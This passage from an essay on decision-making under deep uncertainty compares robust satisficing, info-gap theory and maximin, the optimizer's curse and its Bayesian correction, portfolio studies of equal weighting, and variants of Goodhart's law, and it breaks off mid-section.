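Philosophers have paid little attention to whether people ought to satisfice robustly. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) take up the question in *Tough enough?* for long-term policy, where the evidence is often too weak to support definite probabilities. They set aside other approaches, such as info-gap theory, and focus on Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts using this method simulate policies in many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in a wide range of them. In one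 study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, analysts compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a mixture of the two under 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

They say robustness is appealing because a policy that is optimal on someone's best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic on others that the evidence doesn't rule out. They treat this as an intuition about rational choice, because experience can't yet support it. The policies play out over decades or centuries, and the methods are only a few decades old.

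Their main worry is that robustness may reintroduce the probability distributions that the method was supposed to avoid relying on. To say that one policy succeeds in a wider range of futures than another, we need a way to measure ranges. A measure that gives every future equal weight behaves like a probability distribution that treats every future as equally likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply that applies when analysts compare policies across probability distributions. If the evidence is truly vague, none of the distributions is the correct one, so a measure over them isn't a probability of anything. They doubt that this will persuade everyone, because researchers in the field often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that a correct distribution exists. The reply doesn't apply when analysts compare policies across futures, because exactly one future will happen.

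Info-gap theory is partly protected from this objection because it compares horizons rather than counting futures. At a demand of 7, B succeeds for every value of u for which A succeeds and for some others, which we can see without weighting the values. We can't compare the colleges this way because Brown and Swarthmore depend on different people. Brown's ability to lose two biologists is reassuring mainly because three departures seem less likely than one. If all of Brown's biologists were about to retire together, the student would be wrong to rely on the count.

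Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust choice should be satisfactory in many cases rather than optimal in many cases. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed the second rule in the 1960s, selecting the policy that is best on the largest share of probability distributions. To compare the rules, Mogensen and Thorstad treat each distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite policy, as in most elections. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every policy it rates as good enough, and the policy with the most approvals wins.

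Starr's rule can suffer from vote-splitting. Suppose that 60% of the voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone. The mixture wins. But if analysts list two versions of the mixture, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may divide equally between them. Taxes then win with 40% against 30% for each version, although no voter's view of taxes has changed. Approval voting avoids this because a voter can approve of both versions. Vote-splitting matters for policy because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

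The advantage depends on the threshold being fixed. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making usually judge a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available policy in each future. Adding a policy to the list can then change whether an existing one counts as satisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold, especially where catastrophe is possible. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it. Ben-Haim's demand is an absolute threshold when it is a fixed level of reward, since A's robustness at that level doesn't depend on the other options.

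Even with a fixed threshold, options can tie. Suppose option C yields the same as B, except that it never yields more than 7. At a demand of 7, B and C both have a robustness of 1, but B is sometimes better and never worse. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as necessary but not sufficient for rational choice, so that a further rule can exclude options like C.

They don't reach a firm verdict on the norm, mainly because approval voting has beaten only one rival. Other voting methods also work without a threshold, and one of them may be a better model for choosing under deep uncertainty.

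## Do the theorems say more than worst-case analysis?

An option's guaranteed reward at a given horizon is a worst case, and both theorems describe how it changes as the horizon grows. Sniedovich has argued since 2006 that info-gap theory is a form of worst-case analysis, while Ben-Haim maintains that the two differ. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but as Ben-Haim says, the two methods as usually applied require the decision maker to know different things.

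### Maximin and the stability radius

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Sniedovich credits the mathematician Abraham Wald with proposing it in 1939 for decisions with unknown probabilities. To apply the rule, we have to specify which outcomes are possible. If the estimate of u can be wrong by at most 2, A may yield as little as 2 and B as little as 6, so we would choose B. If u could be any number, neither option would have a worst outcome, and we could not use the rule to choose between them.

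A stability radius is the radius of the largest ball around a nominal point throughout which some condition holds. Numerical analysts were using the idea by the early 1960s, and it later became standard in control theory. The optimal feedback controller described earlier has a stability radius of 2/3, meaning the machinery can lose up to two-thirds of its strength before the system becomes unstable.

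In *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich shows that info-gap robustness is a stability radius. The proof takes the definition of the stability radius and substitutes the requirement that the option meet the demand, R(q,u) ≥ r, for the stability condition and the sets U(h) for the balls. The result is the definition of robustness. Unlike geometric balls, info-gap sets may extend further in one direction than another, but the calculation is the same.

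Showing that robustness is also an instance of maximin takes slightly more work. The proof in Sniedovich (2008), *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, treats the problem as a game. The decision maker chooses both an option q and a horizon h, and then an adversary chooses the worst u in U(h). The decision maker's score is

f(q,h,u) = h if R(q,u) ≥ r, and −∞ otherwise

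If q meets the demand everywhere in U(h), the score is h. Otherwise, the adversary picks a point where q falls short, and the score is −∞. The decision maker therefore does best by choosing the largest horizon at which some option still guarantees the demand, together with that option. At a demand of 6, A scores 1 with h = 1 and −∞ with any larger h. B with h = 2 scores 2, which is the best possible.

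The proof assumes that every option meets the demand when the estimate is right. Without that assumption, an option that falls short at the estimate scores −∞, whereas Ben-Haim's convention gives it a robustness of zero.

### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, replies that worst-case analysis requires knowing the greatest possible error in the model, which is a fact about the world. A robustness calculation shows only how large an error the decision could tolerate, not how large the error actually is. Ben-Haim adds that when people don't know the probabilities, they usually understand extreme events least, so a method that depends on the worst case relies on their weakest knowledge.

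The two methods can also lead to different choices. Suppose someone knows that the estimate of u may be wrong by as much as 2, and needs a reward of 9. The maximin rule at that horizon selects B, which is guaranteed to yield 6. Robust satisficing selects A, which has a robustness of 0.25 at a required reward of 9 and, as before, is at least as likely as B to meet that requirement, though it could yield as little as 2.

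Sniedovich objects that this comparison fixes the horizon in the maximin model but lets it vary in the info-gap model, although Wald's rule does not require a fixed horizon. He likens this to proving that Australia has no kangaroos by searching only the centre of Melbourne.

Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that a maximin model can always describe a robust satisficer's behaviour, provided we suppose that the person believes in a suitable horizon. For someone who demands a reward of 9 and chooses A, that horizon would be 0.25. But Ben-Haim points out that real decision makers can't adjust their beliefs in this way. A person who thinks the error could be 2 isn't entitled to assume a horizon of 0.25 just because it would make the guaranteed reward acceptable.

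This is a fair point about how people reason, and it's compatible with Sniedovich's proof. The maximin model in the proof maximizes the horizon, while the one in Ben-Haim's comparison maximizes the reward at a given horizon. The phrase "worst case" is similarly ambiguous. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) quotes Ben-Haim's book, which says that maximizing robustness is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis", and contrasts this with a paper Ben-Haim co-wrote, in which a graph's axis is labelled as the worst possible error. An info-gap analysis finds the worst case within each U(h), but it doesn't assume a worst case overall.

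### Fixing a demand or fixing a horizon

A worst-case analyst who varies the horizon makes the same choices as a robust satisficer who varies the demand. For each of four horizons, the table shows the worst-case choice and its guaranteed reward, which then serves as the robust satisficer's demand.

| Horizon | Guaranteed reward of A | Guaranteed reward of B | Worst-case choice | Most robust option when the demand is the higher guarantee |
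| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 9 | 7.75 | A | A at a demand of 9, robustness 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | A | A at a demand of 8, robustness 0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | B | B at a demand of 7, robustness 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | B | B at a demand of 6, robustness 2 |

For a finite list of options, let M(h) be the highest reward that any option guarantees at horizon h. Suppose that each option's guaranteed reward changes continuously with the horizon, and that M falls as soon as the horizon exceeds a particular h > 0. Then the worst-case choices at that h are exactly the most robust options at the demand r = M(h).

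This is because a worst-case choice guarantees r at h, and no option guarantees r at any larger horizon. Its robustness is therefore h, and no option's is greater. Any option that is not a worst-case choice guarantees less than r at h. By continuity, it also guarantees less than r at slightly smaller horizons, so its robustness is below h.

At h = 0 the equivalence can fail because of the convention about zeros. The worst-case choice is then A, but both A and B have zero robustness at a demand of 10.

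Matthias Troffaes and John Paul Gosling prove a similar theorem in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, and give two examples of what goes wrong without its conditions. In the first example, the guaranteed limit on each option's cost jumps as the horizon grows. One option's highest cost at horizon h is h if h is at most 1, and 3 + h if h is larger. The other option's highest cost is always 1 more. If the permitted cost is 3, both options have a robustness of 1, but a worst-case analyst would choose the first option because its highest cost is lower at every horizon.

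In the second example, the best guarantee stays constant. One option's highest cost is 0 up to a horizon of 1 and then rises, while another's is 0 up to a horizon of 2 and then rises. Worst-case analysis at a horizon of 1 ranks them equally, but at a permitted cost of 0 the second is more robust. Each method therefore sometimes breaks a tie that the other leaves, and Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would accept the tie-breaker in both cases.

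Their theorem also covers sets of probability distributions. When several distributions are plausible, the Γ-minimax rule is to choose the option whose highest expected loss over them is lowest. Under the theorem's conditions, the info-gap choice at a permitted loss is the Γ-minimax choice at the corresponding horizon.

Maximality is more permissive, excluding an option only if some other option has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the set. Every Γ-minimax choice is maximal, so the info-gap choice is too, but maximality may also allow many other options.

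In the study's example, inspectors decide how many of 250 imported animals to test for disease. Terminating the herd after a positive test costs 100,000, and letting an infection through costs 10 million. The probability that any one animal is infected is uncertain, and U(h) runs from 0 to h. If the permitted expected cost is 3 million, testing 10 animals is the most robust choice, and it stays within the limit for infection probabilities up to about 0.0015. At that horizon, any number of tests from 1 to 10 is maximal. The info-gap choice falls as the permitted cost falls, reaching 2 tests at half a million. In this example, Troffaes and Gosling could find all the maximal options by varying the permitted cost, though they note that this won't always work.

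### Trivial or general?

In worst-case terms, the trade-off theorem means that allowing for larger errors can't improve the worst outcome. Ben-Haim calls this an elementary result in both max-min theory and info-gap theory. Under the zeroing theorem, if arbitrarily small errors can do harm, the worst outcome is as good as the prediction only when we allow for no error. Neither result is specific to info-gap theory, so neither is a reason to prefer it to maximin. Calculating worst cases at several horizons produces the same robustness curves.

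But the theorems also apply more widely for the same reason. The trade-off requires only a family of nested sets, and the members can be probability distributions. Suppose an analyst describes u by a distribution with an estimated mean of 0, and the estimate may be off by up to h. A's lowest expected reward is then 10 − 4h, and B's is 8 − h. These are the same formulas as before, so A's expected reward of 10 has zero robustness to errors in the mean. This supports Ben-Haim's view that adding probabilities to a model doesn't remove the problem, because the probabilities may be wrong too.

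The proofs are short because they use very little information about the problem. Both a worst-case analyst and a robust satisficer still have to calculate how steep the curves are and whether they cross.

### Beyond the first failure

Sniedovich's more damaging objection is that robustness is local. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich (2011) describes an Invariance Theorem, by which vast regions of the possible values of u may not affect the result. The review calls these regions "No Man's Land".

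Suppose an option has a robustness of 1 at some demand. Then every set U(h) with h slightly above 1 contains a u for which the option falls short of the demand. Because the sets are nested, all the larger sets contain that u too, so the option can't guarantee the demand on them either. We could therefore change its reward in any way outside U(1.01), and its robustness would still be 1.

The more robust option can therefore be much worse over most of the range. Suppose a town needs 7 megawatts and is choosing between two generators. The gas generator delivers 8 megawatts if the temperature is less than 2 degrees from the forecast, and otherwise shuts down. The diesel generator delivers 8 megawatts at every temperature except between 1 and 1.1 degrees above the forecast, where vibration reduces its output to 6.9. The gas generator's robustness is 2 degrees and the diesel generator's is 1. But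 if the forecast is wrong by 5 degrees, the gas generator delivers nothing, while the diesel generator still delivers 8 megawatts.

The journal *Risk Analysis* published both sides of this dispute in one issue, with the objection in Sniedovich (2012), *Fooled by Local Robustness*, and a reply in Ben-Haim's article on why risk analysis is difficult. Ben-Haim writes that the "No Man's Land" objection misses the point, because every theory of robustness starts from the analyst's models and assesses how much error they can tolerate. Small robustness justifies confidence only near the model, while large robustness justifies it over a wide range. He also says that using a whole family of expanding sets, instead of a single set, makes the analysis non-local.

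The whole robustness curve does help in comparing the generators. If the town could manage with 6.9 megawatts, the diesel generator's robustness would be unlimited, while the gas generator's would still be 2. The town could then see how little it loses when the diesel generator falls short. But suppose the vibration stopped the diesel generator completely. Its robustness would then be 1 at every demand above 0 and up to 8 megawatts, compared with 2 for the gas generator, and neither curve would show that the diesel generator works almost everywhere else. The sets expand without limit, but the calculation doesn't use them beyond the first failure.

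Sniedovich recommends examining the entire range of possible values, or a large enough sample to represent it. If the temperature can be up to 20 degrees from the forecast in either direction, the gas generator meets the town's need in 10% of the range, and the diesel generator does so in 99.75%, even if it stops in the narrow band. But these percentages give every degree equal weight. An even spread on one scale is uneven on another, as with density and specific volume, so a global comparison requires choosing weights, which info-gap theory was designed to avoid.

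Ranking options by robustness depends on a different judgement, that errors close to the estimate matter more than distant ones. The gas generator might be the better choice if forecasts were nearly always within 2 degrees, but there would be little reason to choose it if the forecast were a wild guess. Ben-Haim's theorems linking robustness to the probability of success avoid this problem when their conditions hold. However, Sniedovich quotes a 2009 Technion doctoral thesis by Lior Davidovitch, who expects strong results of this kind to be very rare when several quantities are uncertain. *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory* also mentions info-gap researchers who have added assumptions about likelihood or required the estimate to be reasonable.

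A decision maker who doubts the estimate can at least repeat the calculation with other estimates. If the forecast were 5 degrees higher, the gas generator's robustness would be zero and the diesel generator's would be 3.9 degrees.

The trade-off theorem survives the locality objection, because an option that guarantees a demand out to some horizon does so whatever happens further away.

Zeroing still holds too, but it depends only on the rewards at values of u arbitrarily close to the estimate. Suppose we changed A so that it yielded 1,000 whenever u was below −0.001. A would still have zero robustness at its predicted reward of 10, because u could be −0.0005, where A yields 9.998. So we can't use zeroing to show that an option does badly when its model is badly wrong, which is the case Ben-Haim's argument against optimizing is about. To find that out, we have to look at what the option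 yields when the errors are large.

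## How does zero robustness differ from the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse also concerns options that fall short of their predictions, but unlike zeroing, it gives the average size of the shortfall. If a decision maker estimates the values of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average). This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as options that are good. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses it to explain why the checkout lane we choose tends to be slower than we expected.

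### How the curse arises

Let E and T be the estimated and true values of the chosen option, and E′ and T′ those of the option that is truly best. Then

E − T ≥ E − T′ ≥ E′ − T′

The first inequality holds because no true value is higher than T′, and the second because no estimate is higher than E. The truly best option does not depend on the estimates, and its own estimate is unbiased, so E′ − T′ is zero on average. The disappointment E − T is therefore at least zero on average. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. The average disappointment is above zero if any other option's estimate has a chance of being higher than the truly best option's.

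Suppose every option has a true value of 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of n estimates is below x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that a single estimate is below x. The average disappointment is the mean of the highest estimate, since the true value is 0.

| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate |
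| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

With 10 options, the winner's estimate is too low only if all 10 estimates are, which happens once in 1,024 times.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If the values are −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these disappointments, fixing a simulation error in the original paper, which had 0.22 instead of 0.54. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

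Shared errors also weaken the curse. Take two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the estimates are always equal, and the chosen one is off by 0 on average.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions fitted directly to data and relates it to overfitting.

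### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are worth. Suppose the true values come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and each estimate adds independent normal noise with variance σ². Given an estimate ṽ, the expected true value is

μ + k(ṽ − μ), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision (the inverse of its variance). It is a standard Bayesian result that Senn (2008) also uses. A noisier estimate has a smaller k, so the correction pulls the prediction further towards the prior mean.

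If the prior is right, the correction removes the expected disappointment. The choice depends only on the estimates, so the decision maker picks the same option in every case with the same estimates, and across those cases that option's true value averages its corrected prediction. For example, with 10 options, μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of √2 and the highest averages 2.18. Here k is 1/2, so the chosen option's corrected prediction averages 1.09, which is also its average true value.

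The correction doesn't change which option comes first in this example, because μ, τ and σ are the same for every option and a higher estimate therefore always gives a higher corrected prediction. Someone who knows that they suffer from the curse may have no reason to choose a different option, but they may have a reason to choose none. If an option must be worth more than 1.5 to justify acting, an estimate of 2.18 passes and a corrected prediction of 1.09 does not. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, similarly finds that the best correction depends on the decision maker's objective.

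If some estimates are noisier than others, correcting them can change their order. Suppose the predictions of 10 for A and 8 for B have independent errors with standard deviations of 4 and 1, and that τ is 3. Then k is 0.36 for A and 0.9 for B. With a prior mean of 5, the corrected predictions are 6.8 for A and 7.7 for B, so B has the higher expected reward. With a prior mean of 7.5, they are 8.4 and 7.95, so A does. The order changes at a prior mean of about 6.67.

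Ben-Haim objects to the correction by asking of its probability distributions, "where do you get these pdf's?" Sometimes the options themselves provide part of the answer. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the prior as something to learn too. With a hundred comparable options and a known amount of noise, the average of the estimates is a good guide to μ and their spread to τ. With only A and B, the estimates provide very little information about μ or τ.

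### Comparing the curse with zeroing

Suppose A is the only option and its prediction of 10 is unbiased. The optimizer's curse doesn't arise because there is no selection, so A yields 10 on average. Its robustness at a demand of 10 is still zero.

The curse can also occur without zeroing. Suppose a traveller wants the hotel with the most free rooms. A clerk's count for each hotel has a 90% chance of being right, a 5% chance of being one too high and a 5% chance of being one too low. If U(h) contains every whole number within h of the count, it contains only the count until h reaches 1, so the prediction for each hotel has a robustness of 1. But if 10 hotels have the same number of free rooms, there is a 40% chance that at least one count is too high, so the highest count is about 0.4 rooms too high on average.

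| | Optimizer's curse | Zeroing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities | Needs a distribution of estimation errors | Needs none |
| Other options | Needs at least one | Needs none |
| Conclusion | The chosen option falls short on average | The prediction is not guaranteed if there is any error |
| More accurate estimates | Reduce the average shortfall | Leave robustness at the prediction at zero |

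Ben-Haim's notes analyse the same noisy estimates with info-gap theory. If an option's true value may differ from its estimate by up to h times s, its robustness is again the estimate's margin above the demand, divided by s. The notes call this margin a regret and use the same word for the disappointment in the curse. But the disappointment is the estimate minus the true value, which the decision maker doesn't know, while the margin is measured from a demand that the decision maker chooses.

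Robust satisficing is also subject to the optimizer's curse. If s is the same for all 10 options in the earlier example, the option with the highest estimate is the most robust at any demand below that estimate. A robust satisficer would therefore pick the same option as a maximizer, and would overstate that option's margin above the demand by 1.54 on average.

This also limits Ben-Haim's result that the more robust option is more likely to succeed. In the notes, that result requires the true values to be distributed around their estimates, but with an informative prior they are distributed around the corrected predictions. If A and B have a prior mean of 7.5 and the demand is 7.5, A's robustness calculated from the original predictions is 0.625 and B's is 0.5. Yet A has a 65% chance of meeting the demand, and B has a 68% chance.

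Correcting the predictions doesn't prevent zeroing, because the prior may be wrong. If the true prior mean is 1 lower than the analyst assumed, A's corrected prediction is too high by 1 − k, or 0.64, and B's by 0.1. If the prior mean may be off by up to h in either direction, then for any h above 0, neither option is guaranteed to average at least its corrected prediction. With an assumed prior mean of 7.5, the guaranteed averages are 8.4 − 0.64h for A and 7.95 − 0.1h for B. B is more robust to errors in the prior for demands below about 7.87, where the two lines cross.

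### Evidence from portfolio choice

Investors who optimize on estimated returns provide much evidence about how strongly estimation error matters. In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. To use this mean-variance method, an investor must estimate expected returns, variances and correlations, usually from past data.

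*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of a study published three years later, shows how badly a small error can affect the result. In its example, two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is an even split. But if the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the method puts 635% of the investor's money into that asset and raises the extra 535% by selling the second asset short (selling borrowed holdings of it).

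The optimized portfolio has a predicted return of 14.4%. Its true expected return is 8%, the same as the even split's, but its standard deviation is 26% instead of 20%. An error of 1 percentage point produced a shortfall of 6.4 points because the method selects, from all possible mixtures, the one that looks best on the mistaken estimate.

The optimized portfolio is also much more sensitive in info-gap terms. If each asset's expected return may be wrong by up to h percentage points, the optimized portfolio's guaranteed return falls by 11.7 points per unit of h, compared with 1 for the even split. For a required return of 7%, the optimized portfolio has a robustness of 0.63 and the even split has a robustness of 1.5.

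In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal used seven datasets of returns to compare 14 optimizing models, including several designed to reduce estimation error, with the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share of the money into each of N assets. According to the draft, each month they estimated a model's inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months, formed the portfolio and recorded its return in the following month.

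The three measures of performance were the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation), the certainty-equivalent return (the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio) and turnover (the amount of trading). None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weights on any of these measures.

The draft gives monthly Sharpe ratios for the basic mean-variance method, including the ratio it would have achieved if the investor had known the whole period's returns in advance.

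| Dataset | Mean-variance with hindsight | Mean-variance in practice | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US stock market sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |

One of the other models shrinks the estimated returns towards a common mean, much as Smith and Winkler recommend. In the draft, it had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weights in all but one of the reported datasets. The researchers explain that its portfolios were still much closer to the basic method's than to the best ones.

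They also calculated how much data the basic method needs. If the investor knows the variances and correlations but has to estimate the expected returns, optimizing beats equal weights on average only when the number of months of data exceeds

N/(S² − s²)

where S is the highest possible monthly Sharpe ratio and s is that of equal weights. For example, if S is 0.15 and s is 0.12, a portfolio of 25 assets needs about 3,090 months. With figures calibrated to the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that the method needs more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. That is at least 250 and 500 years.

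Errors in expected returns are the main problem. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) reports that they do roughly ten times as much damage as comparable errors in variances when risk aversion is moderate. It also cites a proof that robust optimization leads to equal weights as uncertainty about the distribution of returns becomes extreme.

The optimized portfolios did worse because of sensitivity and selection, since their weights depended heavily on errors in the estimates. Zeroing can't explain these results because, by Ben-Haim's portfolio formula, an equally weighted portfolio also has zero robustness at its own predicted return.

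Other researchers dispute that optimization is to blame. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (*In Defense of Optimization*, 2010) attribute the success of equal weights to short rolling samples, which often imply implausible expected returns. They find that optimized portfolios usually do better when the estimates come from longer samples. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, 2019) find that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from the mean-variance method.

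*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, but more strategies than in the original study did so on some of them. Results for the basic mean-variance method varied widely. Using 120 months of data and after trading costs, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.42 on one dataset of US stock portfolios, where equal weights had 0.19, and 0.06 on a dataset of industry portfolios, where equal weights had 0.22.

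Equal weights may also be hard to beat because they are often close to the best portfolio. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that equal weights approach the best portfolio as the number of assets grows, if a single factor such as the overall market drives all the returns and the remaining risks largely cancel out. In their simulations of such a market, where the best possible annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5, equal weights achieve 0.41 with 5 assets and 0.49 with 50. Real markets are less simple, and for portfolios of S&P 500 stocks grouped by company size, the best weights in hindsight had two to three times the Sharpe ratio of equal weights.

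Investors can combine the two methods. Yuan and Zhou find that a mixture of equal weights and an estimated portfolio outperforms equal weights alone when the number of assets is small relative to the number of months of data, but not when it is relatively large.

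## When does optimizing a wrong model harder make the true outcome worse?

When estimates contain only ordinary random noise, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated (the optimizer's curse), but a higher estimate is still better on average than a lower one. In other cases, pushing a model's objective higher makes the true outcome worse. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives both wordings and uses the example of judging scientists by how often others cite them.

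Both wordings are about the link between a measure and a goal. That link can weaken without the true outcome getting worse, so we need to know when optimizing the measure also worsens the outcome.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms, which often occur together.

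In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. This causes the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The model error here is noise in the estimates, which a Bayesian correction can account for.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in the range where people have observed both, but optimization pushes the choice outside that range. The model has the wrong form. An analyst may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship because the curvature was too slight to notice in the data. Or the relationship itself may change, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

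Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a correlation and the action changes it. If a company builds many windmills where the wind is strongest, the windmills slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant say this requires no uncertainty and no misunderstanding of the relationships, since the wind map was accurate when the company used it. In info-gap terms there is still a model error, because R(q,ũ) has to predict what happens if the decision maker chooses q, and a map of undisturbed wind doesn't predict the wind after the company builds the windmills.

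Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In a well-known story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. In such cases, the true value of u depends on the choice q, because other people respond to that choice. An option's guaranteed reward still holds if their response keeps u within U(h), because it is the reward under the worst u in that set.

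*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that none of these mechanisms implies that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimization always lowers the true outcome. Whether either happens depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

### Changing the option instead of the demand

Let u\* be the true value of the uncertain quantity. The proxy is the predicted reward R(q,ũ), and the true outcome is R(q,u\*).

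The trade-off and zeroing theorems describe how a single option's robustness changes as the decision maker demands a better outcome from it. Neither compares the true outcomes of different options. Someone who optimizes harder changes the option, by searching through more of them or by gaining the power to carry out more extreme ones. To know whether this makes the true outcome worse, we have to check how R(q,u\*) changes as q moves to options with a higher R(q,ũ).

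### An omitted cost

Suppose a farmer spreads an amount q of fertilizer. The extra crop is worth q, but the fertilizer also damages the soil, at a cost of uq²/2. The reward is

R(q,u) = q − uq²/2

The farmer's model leaves out the damage, so ũ = 0 and the proxy is simply q. If u may differ from 0 by up to h, the guaranteed reward is q − hq²/2. Setting this equal to a demand r and solving for h gives

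ĥ(q,r) = 2(q − r)/q²

or zero if this is negative. Both theorems hold for every positive q. Robustness falls as r rises, and it reaches zero at r = q.

Now let the true value be u\* = 0.1.

| Fertilizer q | Proxy | Robustness at a demand of 1 | True outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.18 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.02 | −400 |

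The true outcome is highest at q = 10, and any rise in the proxy beyond that point makes it worse. This is extremal Goodhart, because a farmer who had only used amounts up to 1 would have seen damage of at most 0.05 and could reasonably have ignored it.

Zeroing can't be used to predict the decline, because it applies equally to every q. The third column is useful because it compares the options at a fixed demand of 1. A farmer who needs 1 can see that q = 100 would fail if u were only 0.02.

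Robust satisficing avoids the disaster here if the demand is modest. For a demand of r, the robustness 2(q − r)/q² is greatest at q = 2r, where it equals 1/(2r). A farmer who demands 1 therefore chooses q = 2 and gets 1.8, which meets the demand but is well below the maximum of 5. A farmer who demands 5 chooses q = 10, the true optimum. But a farmer who demands 20 chooses q = 40 and gets −40, because even this most robust choice has a robustness of only 0.025, and the actual error is four times as large.

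### The theorems without the decline

Suppose a merchant ships q crates of fruit, each worth 1 on arrival, and spoilage costs u for each crate shipped. The reward is q(1 − u). The merchant's model ignores spoilage, so again ũ = 0 and the proxy is q. The guaranteed reward is q(1 − h), which gives

ĥ(q,r) = 1 − r/q

or zero if this is negative. For any positive shipment q, robustness falls as the demand rises and is zero when the demand is q, so both theorems hold here too.

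This time, robustness at a fixed demand rises with q. At a demand of 1, it is 0.5 for 2 crates, 0.9 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. With u\* = 0.1, the true outcomes are 1.8, 9 and 90. The gap between proxy and outcome grows from 0.2 to 10, but shipping more is still better, as it is for any u\* below 1. If u\* were above 1, each crate would cost more than it brought in, and every crate from the first would make the outcome worse.

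The two theorems hold for both the farmer and the merchant, but with the same actual error of 0.1, only the farmer can optimize so hard that the true outcome gets worse. So the theorems can't imply that optimizing harder eventually makes the true outcome worse.

### The decline without zeroing

An investor stakes q on a company's survival. Let u be the unexpected fall in the company's sales, in millions. If u is below 1, the company survives and the investor gains q. Otherwise, it fails and the investor loses q. The investor expects no fall, so ũ = 0 and the proxy is again q.

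If U(h) runs from −h to h, each stake has a robustness of 1 at its own prediction, like the fixed-penalty contract, so zeroing fails. If u\* = 1.5, the true outcome is −q, so a stake of 2 loses 2 and a stake of 100 loses 100.

Robust satisficing doesn't help the investor limit the stake. At a demand of 1, every stake of 1 or more has a robustness of 1, so the rule doesn't distinguish between losing 1 and losing 100.

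The trade-off theorem also holds for the investor, though robustness is the same at every positive demand up to q. Because the theorem holds in every example, we can't use it to tell when harder optimization does harm.

### How fast the loss grows

What separates the farmer from the merchant is the loss that the actual error causes:

L(q) = R(q,ũ) − R(q,u\*)

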